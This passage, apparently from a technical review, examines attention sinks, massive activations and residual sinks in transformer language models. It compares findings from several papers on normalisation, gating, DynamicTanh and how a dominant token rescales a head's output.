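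RMSNorm also limits how much a large activation can add to a logit. Suppose one of a vector's 4,096 entries is large and the others are all 0.2. The table gives the entries' sizes after normalisation.

| Large entry before | Large entry after | Other entries after |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 | 45.3 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 63.5 | 0.13 |
| 2,622 | 64.0 | 0.005 |

An entry of 12.8 already reaches 71% of the maximum normalised value. Increasing the entry from 100 to 2,622 raises its normalised value, and its contribution to the logit, by less than 1%. The extra size does make the key more constant, because normalisation then further shrinks the rest of the vector and whatever later layers add to it.

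These figures weaken one step in An and colleagues' argument, which is that normalisation compresses the range of values softmax needs, so feed-forward blocks must compensate with much larger activations. This could explain activations of 10 or perhaps 100, but increasing them further barely widens the range. Guo and colleagues' toy model also developed a strong sink without an unusually long residual-stream vector.

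### Removing massive activations from trained models

Models that have learned to use massive activations depend on them heavily. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four activations to zero in the output of layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same activations to their average values left perplexity at 5.47, so the model needs these activations but does not need them to vary with the text.

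In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) directly tested how very large activations affect sinks. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the beginning-of-text marker. The marker's vector then stayed at most about twice as long as other tokens' vectors. The share of heads with a sink on the marker, normally 85% to 100% in the affected layers, fell to zero.

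Dominance in this trained model therefore depends on the output of that block. However, the intervention changes the direction of the marker's vector as well as its length, and the key matrices had learned to respond to the original direction. Finding out whether a model could learn sinks without massive activations would require training models differently from the start.

### Models trained with other normalisation and feed-forward blocks

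Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained such models with 7 billion parameters, changing either the normalisation or the feed-forward block. The standard model uses pre-norm and SwiGLU.

| Change to the standard model | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra output normalisation | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| Query–key normalisation variant | 42.0 | 92 | 10.0 |
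| DynamicTanh | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |
| GeLU feed-forward block | 69.3 | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer | 58.9 | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks only | 73.9 | 637 | 10.8 |

The second model normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any one block can add. Its largest activation was about a seventh of the standard model's, and its sink ratio was almost the same. The third model keeps this output normalisation but normalises the attention block's input only for queries and keys. Its largest activation was 92, but 42.0% of its heads still had a sink.

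Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from the third model that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. The result has another possible explanation. In this design, value vectors come from the unnormalised residual stream, so a massive activation could produce a very long value vector. Training would then strongly favour small activations, whatever their effect on queries and keys.

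DynamicTanh, used in place of RMSNorm, squashes each entry separately, so one huge entry cannot shrink the others. A model with DynamicTanh therefore cannot produce a nearly constant key in the way described above. Yet it had a higher sink ratio than the standard model, and the first token was still dominant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not explain in detail how this model forms sinks, but the result is strong evidence that sinks do not need massive activations.

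The quadratic amplifier describes how SwiGLU models produce massive activations, but the feed-forward results show that other designs can produce them without it. A GeLU block passes large positive values through almost unchanged and does not multiply two projections together, so its output does not grow quadratically. It still produced an activation of 3,369. In models with single linear layers or only attention blocks, activations built up gradually over several layers and stayed below 700, but more heads had sinks than in the standard model.

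Changes to the training settings also affected sinks and massive activations differently:

| Training setting | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Twice as much training data | 63.3 | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 33.8 | 12,275 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0 | 42,365 |

The model with the most sinks has the smallest activations, and the two with the fewest sinks have the largest. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the short test sequences covered only positions without training loss.

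### Why activations reach the thousands

If a value of 100 is enough to control the normalised vector, something else must push activations into the thousands. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes that gradients building up at dominant tokens cause this growth. In the models tested, the gradient at the first token's normalised vector was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

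RMSNorm reduces this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. If g is the gradient at its output and γ its vector of learned factors, the gradient at its input x satisfies

‖gradient at x‖ ≤ max|γ| × ‖g‖ / rms(x)

The root-mean-square size of the first token's vector in Llama 2 7B is about 46, while most entries of an ordinary token's vector are well below 1. For the same g, the bound is therefore on the order of 100 times lower for the first token. Unlike the effect on logits, this reduction does not level off, and each doubling of the activation halves the bound again.

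To test the explanation, the researchers weakened the gradients that flow back through short value vectors. They replaced each value vector v with

v̂ = v × ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a positive scale. This greatly reduces the gradients at dominant tokens, but it also shortens the value vectors themselves. A control version kept the original values when computing the output and applied the new formula only to the gradients.

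In models with 300 million parameters, both versions greatly reduced the massive activations but left many strong sinks. The full version did the same at 1 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 22.83 on Wikipedia text, compared with 22.84 for the standard model. The control is the most informative result because its attention formula and value vectors are exactly those of an ordinary transformer. Softmax attention with sinks can therefore train without producing massive activations if something else reduces the gradients.

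McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) support the link between size and gradients in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. In a trained model with 51 million parameters, they set large entries of the dominant token's vector to zero, one at a time. The gradient rose as the vector's root-mean-square size fell, and the product of the two stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest entry changed the overall size by only about 5%, so in this small model the reduction in the gradient depends on many large entries together.

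The bound explains why large activations are useful, but it doesn't determine how large they should be. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay largely limits their size. The peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, the activation did not peak during the training run. This fits the 7-billion-parameter results, where removing weight decay tripled the largest activation while the sink ratio fell.

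Which entries become very large appears to be arbitrary. Three versions of the open model Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed had none of their three largest entries in common. The positions of the large entries in Llama 2 7B, such as 1415 and 2533, are probably accidents of its training run.

### Softmax as the root cause, or an accident of architecture

An and colleagues call softmax attention the root cause of massive activations, with normalisation and residual connections as contributing constraints. Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard the co-occurrence of massive activations and sinks as largely an accident of the pre-norm design. The first claim is about where massive activations come from and the second is about whether sinks can occur without them, so the two overlap less than they seem to.

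There is good evidence that softmax contributes to massive activations. GPT-2 with sigmoid attention had no extreme activations, and the gates that Bondarenko and colleagues added made activations much smaller. But softmax alone is not sufficient to produce them. The model with query–key normalisation kept softmax and most of its sinks, yet its largest activation was only 92. The gradient experiment suppressed massive activations while keeping both softmax and pre-norm. Ran-Milo's theorem also connects softmax with a dominant token, not with a large activation. It is therefore too strong to call softmax the root cause of massive activations, though its sum-to-one rule may be one of the conditions that usually produce them.

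Calling massive activations an "accident" is accurate in that models can have sinks without them and perform just as well. It is less accurate for standard pre-norm models, where, according to the gradient explanation, sinks systematically promote massive activations during training. Attention heads then come to rely on the nearly constant key that these activations provide, so removing the activations from a trained Llama model also removes its sinks.

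## Large activations that softmax does not explain

Massive activations occur in a few tokens, mostly those that dominate attention. Many models also have an entry of the residual stream that is unusually large for nearly every token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such an entry a residual sink and argues that it works through RMSNorm much as a dominant token works through softmax, by making the other values smaller while contributing little itself.

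### Residual sinks in four models

Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four open models, averaged the absolute value of each entry over all tokens and layers, and ranked the entries by size.

| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | strong | above 1,000 in entries 1806 and 1423 | entry 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | present | present | present |
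| Qwen3-Next | weak | none (maximum 38.5) | entry 1572 |
| gpt-oss | mostly replaced by the sink logit | none | present |

In the first model, entry 1423 is both a massive activation and a residual sink, since it is enormous for the first token and consistently large for most others. The two phenomena can also occur separately, as in the other models. Qwen3-Next has gates on its attention output and no massive activations, yet entry 1572 is larger than every other entry across tokens. Qiu and colleagues set no numerical threshold for a residual sink, so an entry gets the label if it clearly stands out from the rest.

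The gpt-oss result suggests that residual sinks do not depend on attention weights having to sum to one over the real tokens. It is weak evidence about softmax itself, because gpt-oss still uses softmax. Linear attention provides a better test because it computes no softmax weights and instead stores a running summary of earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix. Qiu and colleagues trained a linear-attention model with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Its largest activation was 510, compared with 6,000 in the softmax model. The massive activations were gone but the residual sinks remained, so softmax attention cannot be the cause of the sinks.

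### How one large entry rescales the others

One large entry raises the root-mean-square size that RMSNorm divides by, and so shrinks all the other entries. Take a vector of 4,096 entries in which one entry has size a and the rest have size 1. After normalisation, each ordinary entry has size

1 / √((a² + 4,095) / 4,096)

| Large entry before | Large entry after | Ordinary entries after |
|---|---|---|
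| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 45.3 | 0.71 |
| 640 | 63.7 | 0.10 |

The effect is negligible until the large entry approaches 64, the square root of the number of entries. Beyond that, each doubling of the large entry roughly halves the others.

The normalised vector always has length 64, and the large entry takes up more of it. The learned factors applied next can change the length. If the factor is 0.004 for the large entry and 1 for all the others, the large entry becomes 0.18 in the third row and 0.25 in the fourth, and the length of the whole vector falls to about 45 and 6.4 respectively.

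Qiu and colleagues found such a factor in a model with 24.6 billion parameters, where entry 304 was the residual sink. Most of the learned factors were close to 1, but entry 304's was far from 1 in every layer and as low as 0.004. The blocks that read the normalised vector therefore receive very little of entry 304 itself, just as a head receives little from a dominant token with a short value vector.

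An appendix to the paper turns this into a bound. Let r be the large entry's share of the vector's length, λ the largest learned factor, and ελ an upper limit on the factor for the large entry. The root-mean-square size of the output is then at most

λ √((1 − r²) + ε²r²)

When ε is small, the bound falls towards zero as r approaches 1. The bound is exact if the factor for the large entry equals ελ and all the other factors equal λ.

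The algebra shows that a large entry can rescale the rest, but not that models produce residual sinks for this purpose. A very small learned factor could also mean that training has suppressed an unwanted entry. Rescaling is useful only if it differs between tokens. If the large entry and the typical size of the others were the same for every token, the rescaling would be a fixed multiplier, which the learned factors could supply on their own.

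### Capping the activations

To test whether models need the large values, Qiu and colleagues trained several versions of the 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens each. They kept the total number of parameters constant by adjusting the width of the feed-forward blocks. Some versions had gated attention, which removes most massive activations and leaves mainly the residual sinks.

| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
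|---|---|---|---|
| standard | none | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| standard | cap at 10 or 100 | – | diverged |
| standard | cap at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| standard | sigmoid in feed-forward block | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| gated | none | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| gated | cap at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| gated | cap at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| gated | sigmoid in feed-forward block | 800 | 1.955 |
| gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
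| gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

With standard attention, capping the residual stream at 100 made training diverge early, and capping it at 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes. With gated attention, the model tolerated even a cap of 10. Qiu and colleagues conclude that disrupting the rescaling in attention is the main source of instability, and that residual sinks also contribute to performance.

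The second conclusion has much weaker support than the first. A cap of 10 raised the gated model's loss by 0.003, which is a 0.3% increase in perplexity. The paper gives only one loss per setting, so this difference could be chance variation between runs. A cap of 10 also does not completely rule out rescaling. In these vectors of 2,048 entries, an entry of 10 shrinks the others by only 2% if they are of size 1, but by 59% if they are of size 0.1. The model could have kept some of the effect by making its ordinary entries smaller.

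The divergence under standard attention doesn't show that softmax models need large activations either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with query–key normalisation that had no large activations and performed as well as their standard model. A cap is cruder than normalisation because it usually blocks the gradient through any entry above the limit, so the model gets no signal to lower that entry. If large activations protect dominant tokens from large gradients, as the gradient experiments suggest, a cap also removes this protection.

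Trained models also differ in how much they depend on massive activations. Setting these activations to zero severely degrades Llama 2 7B, but in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report that it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no clear property that separates the models that depend heavily on massive activations from those that do not.

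The feed-forward results are better evidence for the rescaling account. Replacing the SiLU function in SwiGLU with a sigmoid limits how large the block's output can become. This raised the loss by 0.011 with standard attention but lowered it by 0.002 with gated attention. SwiGLU's usual advantage may therefore come partly from producing large activations easily, which matters less when attention is gated.

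### A learned vector before normalisation

If rescaling is what matters, a model should be able to keep it without large values in the residual stream. Qiu and colleagues tested this with PreAffine, which multiplies the vector entry by entry by a learned vector λ₁ before normalising it:

PreAffine(x) = RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ x)

The learned factors in λ₁ can affect the root-mean-square size, unlike the usual learned factors, which are applied after normalisation. If a factor in λ₁ is 7.19, an entry of 100 that it multiplies affects the other entries as much as an entry of 719 would without the factor.

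Adding PreAffine to the gated 2-billion-parameter model reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, with a slightly lower loss. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single entry stood out across tokens any longer. However, one factor in λ₁ reached 7.19, while the factor after normalisation for the same entry was only 0.06. The model still amplified one entry before normalisation and suppressed it afterwards, but the amplification now came from a weight. Similarly, a learned key or a sink logit can replace a dominant token.

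The timing during training fits this account. In the larger model with PreAffine, large activations appeared in the first tenth of training and then quickly shrank. Qiu and colleagues suggest that λ₁ is too small at first to replace the large activations, so the model relies on them until λ₁ has grown.

### A gate after normalisation

GatedNorm provides the rescaling directly. It computes a gate from the normalised vector y and multiplies the two entry by entry:

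g = σ(W_up SiLU(W_down y)),  y′ = g ⊙ y

Here σ is the sigmoid. W_down reduces the vector to 16 entries and W_up expands it back to full width, so the gates add only 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, about 0.2%. The gates make the model roughly 5% slower.

In the gated-attention model, GatedNorm reduced the largest activation to 430 and the loss to 1.951. Adding a sigmoid in the feed-forward block reduced them further, to 280 and 1.948, the lowest loss of any softmax-only version. In the linear-attention model, the largest activation fell from 510 to 110 and the loss from 1.933 to 1.929. The 24.6-billion-parameter model with GatedNorm never developed large activations during training. With no oversized entry to suppress, its most extreme learned factor was 0.73, compared with 0.004 without the gate.

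Qiu and colleagues also tried a version of GatedNorm with a single gate value for the whole vector, which can only rescale it. This reduced the residual sinks about as much as the entry-by-entry gate did, but the loss stayed close to that of the model without GatedNorm. That is good evidence that residual sinks act as a scale factor, since a pure scale factor can replace them. It also suggests that the entry-by-entry gate lowers the loss because it can adjust each entry separately.

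Replacing the gate's sigmoid with tanh, SiLU or no function made large activations fluctuate during training in the entry-by-entry version and made the single-value version diverge.

### Larger models and 4-bit arithmetic

Qiu and colleagues then tested both methods in two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Both models combine linear and softmax attention and have gated attention throughout. The smaller one has 7.4 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 41.7 to 42.9 with PreAffine and to 43.1 with GatedNorm.

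The table gives the same average for the 24.6-billion-parameter model after 500 billion training tokens, at 16-bit precision and with 4-bit weights and activations. SmoothQuant shifts some of the activations' range into the weights before rounding.

| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| With PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
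| With GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

The GatedNorm model had the highest scores and lost the least in 4-bit arithmetic. With SmoothQuant, it lost 1.2 points, while the PreAffine model lost 2.8 and the model with neither method lost 1.5. The differences were larger on a multilingual mathematics test, where the GatedNorm model lost 3 to 4 points and the other versions lost 7 to 9.

More than a third of GatedNorm's 2.1-point gain at 16-bit precision comes from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7. Scores on most of the other ten benchmarks also rose, but by less.

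PreAffine halved the largest activation in this model but made the 4-bit results worse, so the size of the residual stream's largest value is a poor guide to how well a model tolerates rounding. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that PreAffine only moves the large values into the normalisation step, whereas GatedNorm makes the activations smoother throughout.

### The conflict over DynamicTanh

If models need to rescale their vectors through RMSNorm, they should do worse with DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately:

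DynamicTanh(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The learned number α is the same for every entry and every token, and γ and β are learned vectors.

When Qiu and colleagues used DynamicTanh in a 2-billion-parameter model, training diverged at the standard model's learning rate and converged only at the lowest of the four rates they tried. The largest activation was 73, but the loss was 2.216 instead of 1.964, a 29% higher perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no such degradation in their 7-billion-parameter models.

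Two other studies provide comparisons. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced DynamicTanh in *Transformers without Normalization* and trained Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters with it. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) used DynamicTanh as a baseline for their replacement for RMSNorm in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*. In the table, a positive change means that DynamicTanh was worse.

| Study and model size | Training tokens | Learning rate, DynamicTanh | Learning rate, RMSNorm | Change in loss |
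|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, 2B | 120 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 43 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.252 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 7B | 100 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | about −0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 7B | 200 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 70B | 200 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00 |
| Byun and colleagues, 374M | 7.5 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.082 |
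| Byun and colleagues, 1B | 20 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.015 |

The learning rate is the most obvious difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate about 14 times higher than that of the 7-billion-parameter models, but their DynamicTanh model needed a rate nearly nine times lower than their standard model's. Lowering the rate can itself raise the loss. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' standard model, cutting the rate to a quarter raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, an increase in loss of about 0.16. A low learning rate could therefore account for much of the 0.252. Training a standard model at 5 × 10⁻⁴ would separate the two effects, but Qiu and colleagues did not report such a run.

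Byun and colleagues suggest that DynamicTanh needs low learning rates because the residual stream tends to grow with depth and α does not adjust to each token as RMSNorm does. Once αx is well above 1, tanh is almost flat, so the function discards differences in size and passes back little gradient. In their 1-billion-parameter model, higher learning rates made the residual stream's variance grow sharply with depth. In their simulation of 32 random layers of width 2,048, DynamicTanh avoided this flat region only if α was below about 0.5.

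The second likely difference is the starting value of α. Zhu and colleagues report that it rarely matters except in language models, where the best value depends on the model's width. The best values were 1.0 before attention blocks and 0.5 elsewhere at a width of 2,048, and 0.8 and 0.2 at a width of 4,096. They also had to multiply the token embeddings by a learned number, initially the square root of the width, because training otherwise made little progress. Qiu and colleagues describe a search over learning rates but mention neither adjustment. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, who helped introduce DynamicTanh, also worked on the 7-billion-parameter study, so that team probably knew how to set it up.

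Byun and colleagues also found that DynamicTanh did much worse than RMSNorm in a short run with 3 billion parameters, with a loss of 3.877 compared with 3.203. They started α at 0.2 and 0.05, the values that Zhu and colleagues found best for the much wider 34- and 70-billion-parameter models, so a poor starting value may have contributed. Owen and colleagues had better results when they combined DynamicTanh with a method that controls the variance of the weights. The combination reduced massive activations and preserved performance on downstream tasks.

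Qiu and colleagues' own explanation is that DynamicTanh removes the rescaling, and they tested this by adding gates. With gated attention, the DynamicTanh model trained stably at the standard learning rate but did best at about half that rate, with a loss of 2.041. Adding a second gate after each DynamicTanh layer reduced the loss to 1.969, which is 0.018 above the matching RMSNorm model. The gates clearly help, but they also allowed a learning rate four times higher, so the improvement cannot be attributed to rescaling alone.

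Their results table also lists the plain DynamicTanh model as having no rescaling in attention, although DynamicTanh replaces only the normalisation layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' DynamicTanh model had more sinks than their standard model. If those sinks scale the heads' outputs, the model lost only the rescaling through RMSNorm, and that loss did no harm.

These studies fit the claim that outlier-driven rescaling lets a model train at high learning rates without careful tuning. They do not support the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that such rescaling is "essential for Transformer training", because large models without any way for one entry to rescale the others can match models that use RMSNorm.

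### Why rescaling might help

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why rescaling is useful for training, and they leave this as an open question.

A residual sink that stays roughly constant may preserve information for later blocks about the size of the other entries, which RMSNorm would otherwise remove. RMSNorm gives the same output when every entry doubles, but if one entry stays at 640 while the other 4,095 double from 1 to 2, the normalised values of those 4,095 nearly double, from 0.10 to 0.20. The experiments with caps and gates do not test this possibility. A direct test would measure how much the residual sink varies from token to token, and whether the model's predictions get worse when it is held constant.

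## How weight on a dominant token scales the rest of a head's output

Softmax can rescale a head's output much as RMSNorm rescales a vector, because a token with a high logit shrinks the weights on all the other tokens by the same factor. If that token also has a value vector close to zero, the head's output is what it would have been without the token, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1.

### Deriving the scale factor

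For one query, let A_sink be the weight on the dominant token and v_sink its value vector. The weights on the other tokens add up to 1 − A_sink. Dividing each of them by this total gives new weights

Ãⱼ = Aⱼ / (1 − A_sink)

which add up to 1. Softmax would give exactly these weights if the dominant token were absent, since its logit affects the other weights only through the denominator they share. If ō is the average of the other value vectors under these weights, the head's output is

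o = A_sink v_sink + (1 − A_sink) ō

and when v_sink is close to zero,

o ≈ (1 − A_sink) ō

In the earlier example, "The cat sat", the token "The" has 84.4% of the weight. Without it, softmax would give "cat" 73% and "sat" 27%, and the head would output (1.19, 1.54). With "The" included, "cat" and "sat" share the other 15.6% of the weight, so they contribute 0.156 times that output, or (0.19, 0.24). The short value vector of "The" adds the remaining 0.08 to the first entry of the head's actual output.

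Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, rewrite the factor as a sigmoid. Let s be the dominant token's logit and LSE the "log-sum-exp" of the other logits, LSE = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Then

1 − A_sink = e^LSE / (e^LSE + e^s) = σ(LSE − s)

LSE is a smooth version of the maximum of the other logits. It is never below that maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of tokens. The factor is one half when LSE equals s, and it approaches 1 when some other token matches the query much better than the dominant token does.

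The formula also covers models with a learned sink logit, such as gpt-oss. In that case s is the learned logit, LSE includes all the real tokens, and the result is exact because a sink logit has no value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives a separate proof for this case and interprets s as a learned threshold for LSE.

The sigmoid form is also useful in practice because fast attention software returns LSE but not the individual weights. Fu and colleagues run ordinary attention over the real tokens and multiply the result by σ(LSE − s), which avoids a slower custom calculation.

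### A worked example

Suppose the dominant token has a logit of 4 and three other tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of those three logits add up to 11.1, so LSE is 2.41 and the factor is σ(2.41 − 4), or 0.17. If the first of the three tokens matches the query better, so that its logit rises to 6, LSE becomes 6.01 and the factor becomes 0.88. The table shows some other changes, and its last column gives the first token's share of the weight that does not go to the dominant token.

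| Case | Other logits | s | Factor | First token's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Better match with the first token | 6, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Worse match with the dominant token | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| All other logits 2 lower | 0, −1, −2 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Query twice as long | 4, 2, 0 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Query twice as long, learned sink logit | 4, 2, 0 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

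The last two rows differ because doubling the query's length doubles the logit of a real token but leaves a learned sink logit unchanged. The same change therefore scales one head's output down and the other's up.

### What the factor depends on

The factor depends on context because the query affects every logit and the other tokens' keys affect LSE. The dominant token's own key adds little variation, since it is almost the same in every text.

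Guo and colleagues found that the dominant token's logit hardly varies either. They appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to a short phrase about summer and winter, and recorded the logits of each appended token's query in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. The logits on the first token and the full stop varied far less than those on other tokens. If this holds beyond this one phrase and layer, s is nearly constant and most of the variation in the factor comes from the other keys. A real dominant token then works much like a learned sink logit.

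The factor also depends on how many tokens the query can attend to. With s = 4 and all other logits at 0, the factor is 0.15 with ten other tokens and 0.95 with 1,000. A head that is off in a short text can therefore start to add unwanted output in a long one.

The factor always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot amplify ō or reverse its sign. The upper limit matters little, because training can make all the value vectors longer. A more serious restriction is that the factor multiplies every entry of ō by the same number. A dominant token therefore cannot scale each entry separately, as the explicit gate described by Fesser and colleagues does.

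The factor also comes from the same logits that select tokens. In the table's second row, a better match raises both the first token's share and the total output. A head can adjust the total separately only by changing s or by shifting all the other logits together, and both require suitable directions in the query and key vectors.

Fu and colleagues argue that a real dominant token leaves less room for distinguishing between the other tokens, because later tokens' queries have to stay close to the dominant token's key while their own keys stay away from it. In two-dimensional projections of queries and keys from texts of about 2,000 tokens, ordinary models showed this separation, whereas models with sink logits or gates had more varied vectors. A two-dimensional projection can hide much of the variation in a 128-entry vector, so the plots do not establish how much precision is lost.

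### Scale, bias and temperature

When v_sink is not zero, the dominant token adds A_sink v_sink to the output. This term is a bias because it adds to the other tokens' contributions instead of scaling them.

Su and colleagues treat the bias as an explanation of sinks in its own right. They rely on a finding by Sun, Chen and colleagues that tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to a head's output at every query position and in every text.

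The bias can stay nearly constant while the scale of the other tokens' contribution varies strongly. Suppose v_sink has length 0.05 and ō has length 1. When A_sink rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the length of the bias grows by 9%, from 0.045 to 0.049, while that of the other tokens' contribution shrinks by a factor of five, from 0.10 to 0.02.

The example also shows that a short value vector can still dominate the output. At a weight of 98%, the bias is more than twice as large as the rest of the head's output. The approximation o ≈ (1 − A_sink) ō is accurate only if the length of v_sink is much less than (1 − A_sink) / A_sink times the length of ō, which is hard to satisfy when the weight is close to 1. For a head that should add nothing, the error hardly matters because the whole output is small.

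Rearranging the exact formula separates the two effects:

o = v_sink + (1 − A_sink)(ō − v_sink)

If v_sink is the same in every text, the head adds it as a fixed bias and scales the difference between ō and v_sink. More weight on the sink token therefore moves the head's output towards v_sink, which is the same as moving it towards zero only if v_sink is zero. Qiu and colleagues, who emphasise the scaling, suggest that the lack of it explains why sigmoid attention can be unstable early in training, when its outputs are large.

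Dividing all logits by a softmax temperature changes how evenly the weights are spread but keeps their total at 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Adding a dominant token with a logit of 4 instead reduces these three weights to 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. Their proportions stay the same, so the head adds the same mixture of these tokens at a smaller scale.

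### Value vectors in trained models

The approximation requires the dominant token's value vector to be short. In all the ordinary softmax models they measured, Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in length compared with those of later tokens.

In models with a sink logit, the first token no longer has to absorb unwanted weight. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that adding a sink logit reduced the first token's share of attention to 0.5% and raised the length of its value vector to 0.99 times that of other tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, the sink logit received 34% to 48% of the attention, and the first token's value vector was again not shortened. This suggests that, in models without a sink logit, the first token has a short value vector because it acts as a sink, not just because it comes first.

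Fu and colleagues also tested whether the remaining length matters. They set the first token's value vector to zero in two Qwen models after each model had processed the prompt. In one version they did this in every head, and in the other only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average. The averages in the table cover nine benchmarks.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Zero in high-sink heads | Zero in all heads |
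|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.42 | 75.46 | 50.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.64 | 87.87 | 87.57 |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |

The loss is negligible in the high-sink heads, as the scaling account predicts. Zeroing all heads, however, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 25 points, though its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed. The paper also calls the drop from zeroing all heads negligible, which is clearly wrong for this model.

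The first token's value vector therefore matters in at least some heads that give that token less weight. This fits the bound Fesser and colleagues proved, which allows longer value vectors as the sink's weight falls. In such heads, the dominant token adds a bias as well as scaling the rest. Replacing the vector with its average over many texts, instead of with zero, would show whether the model depends on variation in that bias.

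### Two heads that switch on and off

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the head and the marker has the shortest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and small otherwise. Barbero and colleagues compare this to an "if-else" statement.

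In the formula, an apostrophe raises LSE well above s, which moves the factor from near 0 to near 1. The head is in the first layer, so no feed-forward block has yet acted on the marker's vector, and this sink therefore does not depend on the amplifying blocks that produce massive activations. Barbero and colleagues expect the clean switching to break down in sufficiently long contexts, as the attention disperses.

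Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero) whose attention pattern depends on the type of text. On program code from GitHub, it attends to a varied set of tokens, while on Wikipedia prose it gives most of its weight to the first token. To check whether this pattern reflects what the head contributes, they set its output to zero. The model's loss rose substantially on code and hardly at all on prose.

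This is direct evidence that a head's contribution can depend on context, and that the contribution is small when the head puts high weight on the first token. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret, but they report that many other heads also switch with context. Ran-Milo cites both heads as models for the trigger task.

Removing the dominant token comes closer than either example to isolating the scale factor from the rest of the head, because it sets the factor to 1 in every head that has no other sink. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the beginning-of-text marker was missing. They also trained a model with about 120 million parameters on sequences that always began with this marker. Removing the marker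 reduced the sink ratio from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

These results show that the models depend heavily on the marker. But removing it also removes the bias A_sink v_sink, so separating the effect of this bias from that of the scaling requires models trained with an explicit version of each.

### Heads that are nearly always off

If 1 − A_sink measures how far a head is switched on, its average over many tokens measures how active the head is. Fu and colleagues calculated this average for each head on 500 GSM8K problems. For Qwen3-Next, which has explicit gates, they averaged the gate values instead.

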